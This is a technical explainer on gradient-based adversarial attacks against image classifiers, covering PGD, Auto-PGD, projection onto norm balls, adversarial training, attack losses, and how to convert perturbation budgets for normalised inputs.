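$$x^{0}=x,\qquad x^{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

On the 0-to-255 scale, the clip function keeps each value between max(0, xᵢ − ε) and min(255, xᵢ + ε), so one operation enforces both the budget and the pixel range. The step size α is 1, so each step changes a pixel value by one level. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4, 10 at ε = 8 and 20 at ε = 16. A pixel that always moves in the same direction needs ε steps to reach the edge of the budget, so the rule leaves a few steps for corrections. Kurakin and colleagues chose this rule heuristically to limit computation.

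They compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3. FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy at the smallest budgets and then hardly improved until ε = 32. It brought accuracy close to zero only at ε = 128, where people could not recognise the images either. The basic iterative method was stronger below ε = 48 and kept the images recognisable. A version that targeted the least likely class made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

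### A worked example

Suppose that changing two pixels changes the loss by

$$\Delta L=\delta_1+2\delta_2-20\delta_2^2$$

and that the L-infinity budget is 0.1, with both pixels far from the limits of their range. The gradient is (1, 2 − 40δ₂). At the original image it is (1, 2), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1 and gains 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.10. The second pixel contributes nothing. Its share of the loss peaks at δ₂ = 0.05, and FGSM carries it over the peak and all the way down the other side.

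Steps of 0.025, starting from zero, do better:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | ΔL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.025, 0.025) | 0.0625 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.075, 0.05) | 0.125 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.1, 0.05) | 0.15 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (0.125, 0.05), projected to (0.1, 0.05) | 0.15 |

The second pixel stops changing at δ₂ = 0.05, where the derivative of the loss with respect to δ₂ is zero. The fifth step would push δ₁ past the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.1. No perturbation within the budget raises the loss by more than 0.15, because the loss always rises with δ₁ and is highest at δ₂ = 0.05.

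*On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes the attack's path as the steps become infinitely small. The point follows the gradient until it hits a face of the L-infinity cube. The coordinates that have reached their bound then stop, the others keep moving along the face, and the loss never falls. In the paper's equation, a stopped coordinate never moves again, whereas a real attack with finite steps can move a pixel back inside the cube if its derivative later changes sign.

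### The PGD algorithm

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) added a random starting point to the basic iterative method and called the attack projected gradient descent (PGD), the name optimisation textbooks use for this kind of procedure. The attack raises L, but the name says "descent" because raising L is the same as lowering −L.

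1. Draw a random starting point. For L-infinity, add to each pixel a number drawn uniformly from −ε to ε, then clip to [0, 1].
2. Compute the input gradient g at the current point.
3. Take a step of size α, which is α sign(g) under L-infinity and αg/‖g‖₂ under L2.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set S, clipping to valid pixel values.
5. Save the new point if its loss is the highest so far.
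6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times, then restart from a new random point. After the last restart, return the best point saved.

Restarting helps because different starting points can lead to different local maxima. Saving the best point matters because sign steps don't shrink as the loss flattens, so the last point can be worse than an earlier one. An attacker who only wants a wrong label should also save any misclassified point, whatever its loss.

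An attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM.

The method was not entirely new in 2017, since the 2013 attack on PDF detectors already took gradient steps and moved the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The term "projected gradient descent" also varies in meaning. Carlini and Wagner use it for gradient descent that only clips to the pixel range after each step, with no fixed budget.

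### Projecting onto the allowed set

Projection replaces a point outside a set by the nearest point inside it, where "nearest" means Euclidean distance whichever norm defines the budget. Let u be the perturbation after the gradient step. Ignoring the pixel range for now, the projections are

$$L_\infty:\ \ \delta_i=\min\big(\max(u_i,-\varepsilon),\,\varepsilon\big)$$

$$L_2:\ \ \delta=u\cdot\min\big(1,\ \varepsilon/\|u\|_2\big)$$

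$$L_1:\ \ \delta_i=\text{sign}(u_i)\,\max\big(|u_i|-\lambda,\ 0\big)$$

The L-infinity projection cuts off whatever exceeds the budget at each pixel. The L2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation by one factor. The L1 projection subtracts the same amount λ from the size of every change, and changes smaller than λ become zero. If u already fits the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise λ is the number that makes the remaining changes add up to exactly ε, and an algorithm can find it by sorting the changes by size. For u = (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) and a budget of 0.4:

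| Budget | Projected perturbation |
|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) |
| L2 | (0.34, −0.20, 0.07) |
| L1, with λ = 0.2 | (0.3, −0.1, 0) |

The altered image's pixel values must also stay within [0, 1]. Under L-infinity, both constraints limit each pixel to an interval, so clipping to one and then the other gives the nearest point in S. Under L1 and L2, the pixels share a budget, and projecting onto the ball before clipping can leave part of it unused.

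If two pixels have values (0.9, 0.5), the L1 budget is 0.4, and a gradient step produces the perturbation u = (0.5, 0.4), then projecting onto the L1 ball gives (0.25, 0.15). The first pixel can rise only to 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.15), which uses 0.25 of the budget. The exact projection onto S is (0.1, 0.3), which uses the full 0.4 and is closer to u. The two-step method reduced the second pixel's change to leave budget for a change in the first that clipping then partly removed.

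Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, show how to compute the exact L1 version. If rᵢ is the room pixel i has left in the direction it is moving, then

$$|\delta_i|=\max\big\{0,\ \min(|u_i|-\lambda,\ r_i)\big\}$$

with λ again set to 0 if the changes already fit the budget, and otherwise chosen so that they sum to ε. In the example, λ is 0.1. The calculation takes about as long as the ordinary L1 projection. They prove that the two-step shortcut never lands farther from the original image, in L1 distance, than the exact projection does, and that under fairly weak conditions it lands strictly closer. An attack that uses the shortcut therefore cannot reach parts of S. On two robust CIFAR-10 models, switching to the exact projection strengthened almost every L1 attack they ran, though for the older attacks the gain was slight.

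The problem is worst for L1 because its usual budgets are larger, so perturbations reach the pixel limits far more often. Croce and Hein use a budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, compared with the standard 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity.

The pixel range also spreads the best L1 step over more pixels, because each pixel soon reaches its limit. For an image with random pixel values, Croce and Hein calculate that the best step changes more than 2ε values on average, so more than 24 at a budget of 12. This partly justifies earlier L1 attacks that changed many pixels at once only to save time.

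### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wanted to train robust networks, and they built PGD into a single statement of that goal:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, 𝒮 is the set of allowed perturbations, and the expectation averages over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training against it. FGSM training fits the same formula, but roughly approximates the inner maximisation with a single linear step.

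If the true inner maximum in the formula is below log 2 for an image, no allowed perturbation changes the image's predicted label. PGD cannot prove that the maximum is this low, because it finds a high value of the loss but cannot show that no higher one exists.

To train the network, they needed the gradient of the inner maximum with respect to the weights. Changing the weights has two effects: it changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and it may make a different perturbation the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says that the second effect drops out of the gradient when there is a single worst perturbation δ*:

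$$\nabla_\theta\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta^*,y)$$

So the trainer can find δ*, hold it fixed, and update the weights as usual. FGSM training also holds its perturbation fixed, but a single step often misses the maximum, and then the theorem doesn't justify the update.

PGD training does not strictly meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires the loss to have a continuous gradient with respect to the weights, but ReLUs and max-pooling make that gradient discontinuous at some points. Mądry and colleagues reply that training will almost never hit those points. The theorem also requires the global maximum, while PGD finds local ones. They correctly reply that a local maximum is the global one within some smaller set of perturbations, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to that set, although the loss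 may rise elsewhere in 𝒮.

Their corollary is also slightly too strong. It says that stepping against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, but this can fail when two perturbations tie for worst. If one causes a loss of θ and the other a loss of −θ, the worst-case loss is |θ|, and at θ = 0 a step that lowers either loss raises the other. Stronger support comes from their training runs, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily.

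### One hundred thousand restarts

A deep network's loss has many local maxima, so PGD might easily get stuck at a poor one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues picked five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the L-infinity ball around each image, continuing each run until the loss levelled off.

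For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the PGD-trained networks. The maxima were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, a direction that FGSM never produces.

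The researchers conjectured from this that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients of the loss, and that a network robust to PGD would resist every such attack. They compared the idea to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power. They conceded that much higher maxima could exist in isolated spots. The experiment makes it unlikely that PGD with more restarts would find such spots around those images, but the researchers did not try a different loss function, which turned out to matter more than adding restarts.

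### How robust the trained networks were

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network against 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3. They used no restarts in training, since each image gets a new random start every time it comes round. An ordinarily trained version of the network had 6.4% accuracy under FGSM. The PGD-trained network did far better, but its accuracy depended on how hard they attacked it:

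| Attack on the PGD-trained MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Restarts matter here even though the maxima had very similar losses. For an image near the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can determine whether the image is misclassified, and the attack needs to succeed in only one of 20 attempts.

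The CIFAR-10 networks faced a budget of ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and PGD training used 7 steps of size 2. These are the results for a wide residual network, trained in three ways:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network showed label leaking and had no robustness to PGD. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 8 points, and the resulting network still misclassified more than half the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues called this significant but "far from satisfactory".

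Larger networks did better with PGD training. A narrower CIFAR-10 network trained the same way had 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training on the same design produced an accurate classifier.

### Choosing the step size

In the worked example, steps of 0.025 happened to land exactly on the best value of δ₂. With steps of 0.04, the second pixel keeps switching between 0.04 and 0.08. Once the first pixel has reached 0.1, the gain alternates between 0.148 and 0.132 and never reaches 0.15, however many steps are taken.

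Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found the same thing in real networks. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps with step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε, and the loss usually levelled off early, below the highest value they could reach. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

No single step size works best against every network. On a CIFAR-10 network that Shafahi and colleagues published in 2019, PGD without momentum left 44.45% accuracy with steps of ε/10 and 48.83% with steps of 2ε. On a network from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, the larger steps were more effective, leaving 61.03% accuracy compared with 69.63% for the smaller ones. A sign step of 2ε moves each pixel to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between corners of the cube of allowed perturbations. Croce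 and Hein compare this to an informed random search, which can work better than small uphill steps when a defence has made the loss surface erratic.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it goes. The user chooses only the number of iterations. The step size starts at 2ε, and the attack reviews it at checkpoints, which for a budget of 100 iterations fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint it halves the step if either of these is true:

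- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far. The checkpoints are far apart at first, so the attack has time to explore with large steps, and get closer together later to allow fine adjustment.

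In the worked example, once the first pixel is at its limit, steps of 0.04 raise the loss only half the time, so the first rule applies. The attack returns to (0.1, 0.04) and halves the step size to 0.02. This moves δ₂ to 0.06, where the loss is no higher. The attack then halves the step size again, and a step of 0.01 moves δ₂ to 0.05, where the loss is at its maximum.

That account leaves out momentum, which Auto-PGD also uses. If z is the point that an ordinary projected step would reach from $x^{t}$, the next point is

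$$x^{t+1}=P_S\big(x^{t}+0.75\,(z-x^{t})+0.25\,(x^{t}-x^{t-1})\big)$$

where $P_S$ is projection onto S. A quarter of the previous move carries over into the next, which smooths the path while the steps are large.

Under L1, the attack also has to choose how many pixel values to change at each step. The L1 version in *Mind the Box* starts with a fifth of them, or 614 of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, and changes fewer as the best perturbation becomes sparser. A variant spends the first 60% of its iterations in larger balls, of radius 3ε and then 2ε, before projecting back to the real budget of ε. Croce and Hein reason that the best points lie on the thin edges of the allowed set, which are hard to find directly but are inside a larger ball.

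### When cross-entropy goes flat

The loss causes a bigger problem than the step size. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, the weights that multiply the logit derivatives in the cross-entropy gradient are all close to zero.

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient is a problem only if it is rounded to zero. Standard single-precision arithmetic does this to numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵. For example, with logits of (11, 0, 0) and the first class correct, each wrong class has a probability of about 0.00002 and the attack works. Multiplying the logits by ten changes no prediction, but it lowers the wrong classes' probabilities to about 10⁻⁴⁸. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and the attack cannot move from its starting point. This is one form of gradient masking, and it can arise unintentionally.

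Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. Almost every entry of the network's input gradient was zero, and PGD barely reduced its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack far more successful.

A loss built directly from the logits avoids the problem. Carlini and Wagner had tested seven objectives for their minimum-norm attack in 2016 and preferred one based on the gap between logits. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

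$$f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}z_i-z_t,\ -\kappa\Big)$$

where z are the logits of x'. The inner difference is negative once t has the largest logit. The constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants: with κ = 0 the objective stops improving as soon as t draws level, and with κ = 50 it keeps improving until t leads by 50.

In their MNIST tests with a random target and clipping to the pixel range after each step, this objective gave a mean L2 perturbation of 3.41, compared with 4.11 for cross-entropy. Both succeeded every time. Three objectives based on softmax probabilities did worse than cross-entropy, although Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven. These three succeeded on only 71% to 74% of attempts, with larger perturbations when they did. A target's probability changes very little near the original image and sharply near the boundary, so no fixed balance between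 perturbation size and success suits the whole search.

They also compared clipping with a substitution that keeps every pixel valid by writing it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimising over w. With the best objective, the mean perturbation was 3.47, so the substitution had no advantage over clipping.

For an untargeted PGD attack, the corresponding loss to maximise is

$$\text{CW}(x,y)=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y$$

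The CW loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Cross-entropy lacks this property, and in the earlier three-class example it was higher for the correct prediction, (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), than for the wrong one, (0.48, 0.50, 0.02). The CW loss is −0.41 for the correct prediction and 0.04 for the wrong one.

The CW loss still grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

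$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The denominator of the DLR loss is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. If the first class is correct, logits of (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) both give −0.5, while the CW loss goes from −1 to −100. A targeted version replaces the numerator with $z_y-z_t$ and the denominator with $z_{\pi_1}-(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2$. The targeted attack, run against the nine most likely wrong classes, beat the untargeted DLR attack with five restarts on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

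### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 43 published models trained for L-infinity robustness, with 100 iterations and five restarts each. The averages below compare Auto-PGD with the fixed-step version that did best most often, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
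| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss lowered average accuracy by 4 to 5 points, and adapting the step size lowered it by 1 or 2 points. Auto-PGD also outperformed the best of six fixed-step variants on 32 of the 43 models with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. In most of the cases where it did worse, the better variant used a 2ε step and the model had misleading gradients. For the few models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

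The loss matters more for some networks than for others, which the averages don't show. These results are for individual CIFAR-10 networks under the same fixed-step attack, at budgets of about 8/255. Pang and colleagues (2020) replaced the usual softmax cross-entropy in training, and their defence appears with and without adversarial training.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
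| PGD training, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Pang and colleagues, adversarially trained | 80.89% | 56.01% | 44.36% | 44.87% |
| Pang and colleagues, not adversarially trained | 93.52% | 85.72% | 0.53% | 0.58% |
| *Bilateral Adversarial Training* | 92.82% | 69.06% | 65.76% | 48.62% |

On the 2017 network, cross-entropy was the best of the three losses. Mądry and colleagues had also seen no gain from the CW loss on their own models, which may be why the weakness attracted little attention at first. On the fourth network, the defence appeared excellent or proved worthless depending on which loss the attack used.

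Every attack in that table uses only first-order information, so the conjecture is false if it means that robustness to PGD on cross-entropy implies robustness to all gradient attacks. The evidence better supports a narrower reading limited to finding higher maxima of the same loss, where Auto-PGD rarely improved much on well-tuned PGD. The conjecture is also well supported for the kind of network that prompted it. AutoAttack, an ensemble of Auto-PGD and two other attacks, left the 2017 CIFAR-10 network with 44.04% accuracy, less than a percentage point below its accuracy under plain PGD. But adversarial training does not guarantee such a small gap, as the 12-point gap for the third network shows.

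The 2017 MNIST network is a harder case. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced its accuracy to 89.40%, while Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56% with a single run of 5,000 queries. Mądry and colleagues found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each acting as a threshold that outputs zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. Small changes to those pixels don't affect the output, which is a real source of robustness, but the gradient there is also zero. PGD therefore can't distinguish a pixel that would affect the output if it rose past the threshold from one that never could, which may be why the random search did better.

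## Setting the perturbation budget and converting it for normalised images

FGSM and PGD both take ε as an input, but researchers state it on different pixel scales. Goodfellow and colleagues used three in the paper that introduced FGSM. Their MNIST budget of 0.25 applied to pixels between 0 and 1, and their CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed inputs with a standard deviation of about 0.5. In their best-known example, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mistake a panda for a gibbon. They describe 0.007 as the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers.

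CIFAR-10 pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the preprocessing only rescaled them, it roughly doubled this standard deviation and every difference between pixel values, so ε = 0.1 allowed a change of about 0.05 on the original scale, or 13 levels out of 255. If it also mixed the values of neighbouring pixels, as some preprocessing of that period did, no single factor converts the budget.

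The 0.007 in the panda example is also easy to misread. It represents about one pixel level out of 255, which would be 0.0039 on a 0-to-1 scale, so the inputs probably had a range about twice as wide, such as −1 to 1, where one level is 0.0078. Copying 0.007 into code for pixels between 0 and 1 allows changes of 1.8 levels instead of one.

### Where the usual values come from

On MNIST, the usual L-infinity budget is 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used for training and testing in 2017. It is close to the earlier 0.25, and both depend on MNIST pixels being nearly black or white. A budget above 0.5 is too large because it lets an attacker turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier can label that. This is not a reason to choose 0.3 over other budgets below 0.5, but Mądry and colleagues used the argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 and had tested only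 FGSM.

Photographs need smaller budgets because their shading carries information. Kurakin and colleagues gave their ImageNet budgets in whole levels on the 0-to-255 scale, from 2 to 16, and Mądry and colleagues did the same for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 and steps of 2. Later papers divide by 255, which gives 8/255 and 2/255. These are now the default budget and step size for the basic iterative method in Torchattacks, a widely used attack library. A copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, except for some models tested at 0.031, which is about 1% smaller, because their original papers used that value.

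For ImageNet, many evaluations use 4/255, one of the budgets Kurakin and colleagues tried in 2016. Wong and colleagues used 2/255, so comparing ImageNet scores requires checking the budget first. The usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which Croce and Hein treated as standard in 2021. L2 budgets are generally less standardised. For example, the sample code published with *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) uses 1.0 in one place and 0.3 in another.

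These values are conventions, useful mainly because papers that use the same one can be compared. Testing at a single value can miss a sharp drop in accuracy that a curve of accuracy against budget would show. When Mądry and colleagues varied ε for their MNIST network, they found such a drop just beyond the 0.3 used in training. To draw this kind of curve, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) finds the smallest successful ε for each image, using a line search followed by a binary search. A binary search alone would assume that an attack that succeeds at one budget succeeds at every larger one, and FGSM doesn't guarantee that.

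### Converting an L-infinity budget

Many classifiers take normalised inputs. For each colour channel c, the preprocessing subtracts a mean μ and divides by a standard deviation s, as in PyTorch's *Normalize*, a function in a popular machine-learning library:

$$z_c=\frac{x_c-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

If a pixel value changes by δ, the mean cancels and the normalised value changes by δ/s:

$$\frac{x+\delta-\mu}{s}-\frac{x-\mu}{s}=\frac{\delta}{s}$$

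The condition |δ| ≤ ε is therefore the same as a limit of ε/s on the normalised value. The step size α becomes α/s, and a random start draws from −ε/s to ε/s. The pixel limits 0 and 1 become

$$\frac{0-\mu_c}{s_c}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1-\mu_c}{s_c}$$

The mean affects only these limits. The deviation affects everything, and because it differs between channels, so does the converted budget.

Foolbox's *Examples*, from the documentation of another attack library, gives the usual ImageNet means and deviations. With those, a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255 convert as follows:

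| Channel | μ | s | Budget | Step | Valid range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | 0.137 | 0.034 | −2.118 to 2.249 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | 0.140 | 0.035 | −2.036 to 2.429 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | 0.139 | 0.035 | −1.804 to 2.640 |

MNIST has one channel, with mean 0.1307 and standard deviation 0.3081. After normalisation, a budget of 0.3 becomes 0.974, and the valid pixel range is −0.424 to 2.821. A pixel at 0.5 has the normalised value 1.199. Raising it by the full budget gives 2.172, which converts back to 2.172 × 0.3081 + 0.1307 = 0.8, the original 0.5 plus the budget of 0.3.

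The conversion has to use the same standard deviations as the classifier's preprocessing, even if they describe the data poorly. Two sets circulate for CIFAR-10, with values of about 0.20 and 0.25. The first is roughly the average spread within an image, and the second is the spread over all pixels in the dataset. Suppose the preprocessing divides the red channel by 0.247 but the attack code converts a budget of 8/255 with 0.202. The limit on the normalised perturbation is then 0.155 instead of 0.127, which allows a change of 9.8 pixel levels instead of 8.

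### Inputs from −1 to 1, and images standardised one at a time

Some networks take inputs between −1 and 1. With μ = s = 0.5, the formula becomes z = 2x − 1, so every budget and step doubles. A budget of 8/255 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, and the limits are −1 and 1. The output range alone doesn't determine the conversion, because some pipelines with the same range use other values of μ and s. Albumentations, an image-processing library, documents a variant that uses the midpoint of each channel's minimum and maximum in the dataset as μ and half the range as s, then clips the result. If a channel runs only from 0 to 0.8 in the dataset, then s = 0.4 and 8/255 becomes 0.078.

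Per-image standardisation, which Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, is harder to handle. It subtracts the image's own mean m(x) and divides by its own standard deviation s(x):

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-m(x)}{s(x)}$$

A perturbation changes m and s as well as the pixels, so dividing ε by the original image's deviation gives the wrong limit. For example, an image with four pixels, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), has mean 0.5, deviation 0.224 and standardised values (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). If an attack darkens the first two pixels by 0.1 and brightens the other two by 0.1, the fixed conversion gives a change of 0.45 in every standardised value. But the deviation rises to 0.316 and the values become (−1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26), so the first pixel's standardised value rises even though the pixel gets darker.

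The gradient changes too. If hᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ, and a bar denotes the average over the image, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{s(x)}\left(h_i-\bar h-z_i\,\overline{hz}\right)$$

A pixel at the image's mean has z = 0. If its h is 0.1 and the average h is 0.3, its true derivative is negative even though its h is positive. An attack that uses the sign of h therefore moves this pixel the wrong way. The correct approach is to keep the perturbation in pixel units and backpropagate through the standardisation.

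### Sign steps survive a fixed rescaling, L2 steps do not

With a fixed μ and s, the derivatives with respect to pixels and normalised values differ only by the factor 1/s:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}=\frac{1}{s_i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

A standard deviation is positive, so the two derivatives have the same sign. An attacker can therefore take the sign on either scale, as long as the step size matches the scale on which it is applied.

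The code in *Adversarial Example Generation* (Inkawhich, 2018), PyTorch's official FGSM tutorial, computes the gradient for a normalised MNIST image and then converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale. It adds ε times the sign of the gradient, clips the result to [0, 1], and normalises it again before classifying it.

Under L2, the size of each derivative matters as well as its sign. Write ζ for the change in the normalised values, so that δᵢ = sᵢζᵢ. The pixel budget becomes

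$$\sum_i s_i^2\,\zeta_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$$

This is an ellipsoid that extends ε/s along each axis, so it is longest in the channels with the smallest deviations. The L2 step follows the gradient in pixel space. Dividing the normalised gradient h by s gives the pixel gradient, and dividing by s again expresses the step in normalised units:

$$\zeta=\alpha\,\frac{h/s^2}{\|h/s\|_2}$$

Here the division is separate for each value. To return an oversized perturbation to the budget, the attack multiplies all of ζ by ε/‖sζ‖₂. Ignoring the pixel range, this gives the nearest allowed point in pixel distance, but generally not in normalised distance.

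If two pixel values have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.4 and the normalised gradient is (1, 1), the pixel gradient is (10, 2.5). With an L2 budget of 0.1 in pixel units, the best perturbation is (0.097, 0.024) in pixel units, or (0.97, 0.06) in normalised units, and it raises the linearised loss by 1.03. An attacker who follows the normalised gradient directly moves both normalised values equally. At the same pixel length, that perturbation is (0.024, 0.097) in pixel units and raises the linearised loss by only 0.49.

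ImageNet's three standard deviations are within 3% of each other, so using the wrong L2 direction has almost no effect there. Using an unconverted radius, however, still shrinks the budget by a factor of more than four. Direction matters more for inputs with very different spreads, such as the features of a malware detector. The same complication arises with L1, where the budget becomes a weighted sum, Σsᵢ|ζᵢ| ≤ ε, and the best single value to change is the one with the largest |hᵢ|/sᵢ.

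### Applying 8/255 to normalised inputs

The most common mistake is to skip the conversion. If PGD runs on normalised ImageNet images with ε = 8/255, the actual budget is 8 × 0.229 ≈ 1.8 pixel levels in red, and about the same in green and blue. The code raises no error, but the attack is about 4.4 times smaller than stated, so the classifier looks more robust than it is. Wong and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with 43% robust accuracy at 2/255. An evaluation with this mistake could report about the same accuracy at 8/255.

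The FGSM results in Inkawhich show how much the mistake can matter on MNIST:

| ε on the 0-to-1 scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.12% |
| 0.05 | 96.05% |
| 0.10 | 87.43% |
| 0.15 | 71.08% |
| 0.20 | 48.59% |
| 0.25 | 27.18% |
| 0.30 | 14.11% |

Applying 0.3 directly to normalised digits allows a pixel change of only 0.092. Interpolating between the table rows suggests that the classifier would then score nearly 89%, compared with 14% under the intended attack.

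A second mistake, which often comes with the first, is to keep the clipping to [0, 1] from attack code written for ordinary pixels. On normalised MNIST digits, this clipping raises the black background from −0.424 to 0, which is a dark grey of 0.13 in pixels. It also lowers pure white from 2.821 to 1, or 0.44 in pixels. That change of 0.56 is almost twice the budget of 0.3 and has nothing to do with the gradient. Because the first mistake weakens the attack and the second damages the image, a plausible accuracy is not evidence that the code is right.

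Someone can also convert the budget twice, for example by passing the red budget of 0.137 to a library that works in pixel units. The attack can then change each value by up to 35 levels.

You can catch all of these errors by converting the original and altered images back to the 0-to-255 scale and finding the largest difference between them. With ε = 8/255, that difference should not exceed 8. Under plain FGSM, any pixel that has a non-zero gradient and isn't clipped at 0 or 255 should change by exactly 8.

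### Putting the normalisation inside the model

A safer design is to treat the normalisation as the classifier's first layer. If f is the network that takes normalised inputs, the attacker works with

$$F(x)=f\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)$$

F takes pixels between 0 and 1, so ε, α and the clipping limits keep their ordinary values. Backpropagation through the first layer divides the gradient by s, which also makes the standard L2 step correct. Per-image standardisation works too, because m(x) and s(x) become part of the function being differentiated. The same attack and settings can then be used on two classifiers with different normalisations.

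Attack libraries follow this design. Kim tells users to scale all images to [0, 1] and add a normalisation layer to the model. Foolbox takes the mean and standard deviation as part of the model's description, together with the bounds (0, 1). A function in its model class switches to different bounds, such as 0 to 255, and updates the preprocessing to match. The user still has to give ε in the new units.

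Torchattacks later added a setting for users who have already normalised their images, which undoes the normalisation before the attack. In *set_normalization_used*, a question on the project's GitHub page, talrub (2024) asked why an attack shouldn't use the same normalised images as training, especially for MNIST, whose pixels lie between 0 and 1 before normalisation. A contributor correctly replied that the attack code works on inputs from 0 to 1, but the user was still unsure. Normalised MNIST values run from −0.424 to 2.821, so the clipping limits and the usual meaning of ε no longer apply.

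Some training code instead leaves the inputs normalised and divides 8/255 by the vector of standard deviations. This is equally correct for L-infinity attacks with a fixed normalisation, provided the code also converts the step size and the pixel limits. It is easier to get wrong, because three settings need converting and forgetting one produces no error.

Gradient-free attacks need the same care with units. Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, compared three ImageNet classifiers at ε = 0.05, or 12.75 levels. They "normalized" all images to [0, 1], meaning that they scaled the pixels to that range without subtracting a mean. Papers in this literature use the word for either operation, often without defining it.

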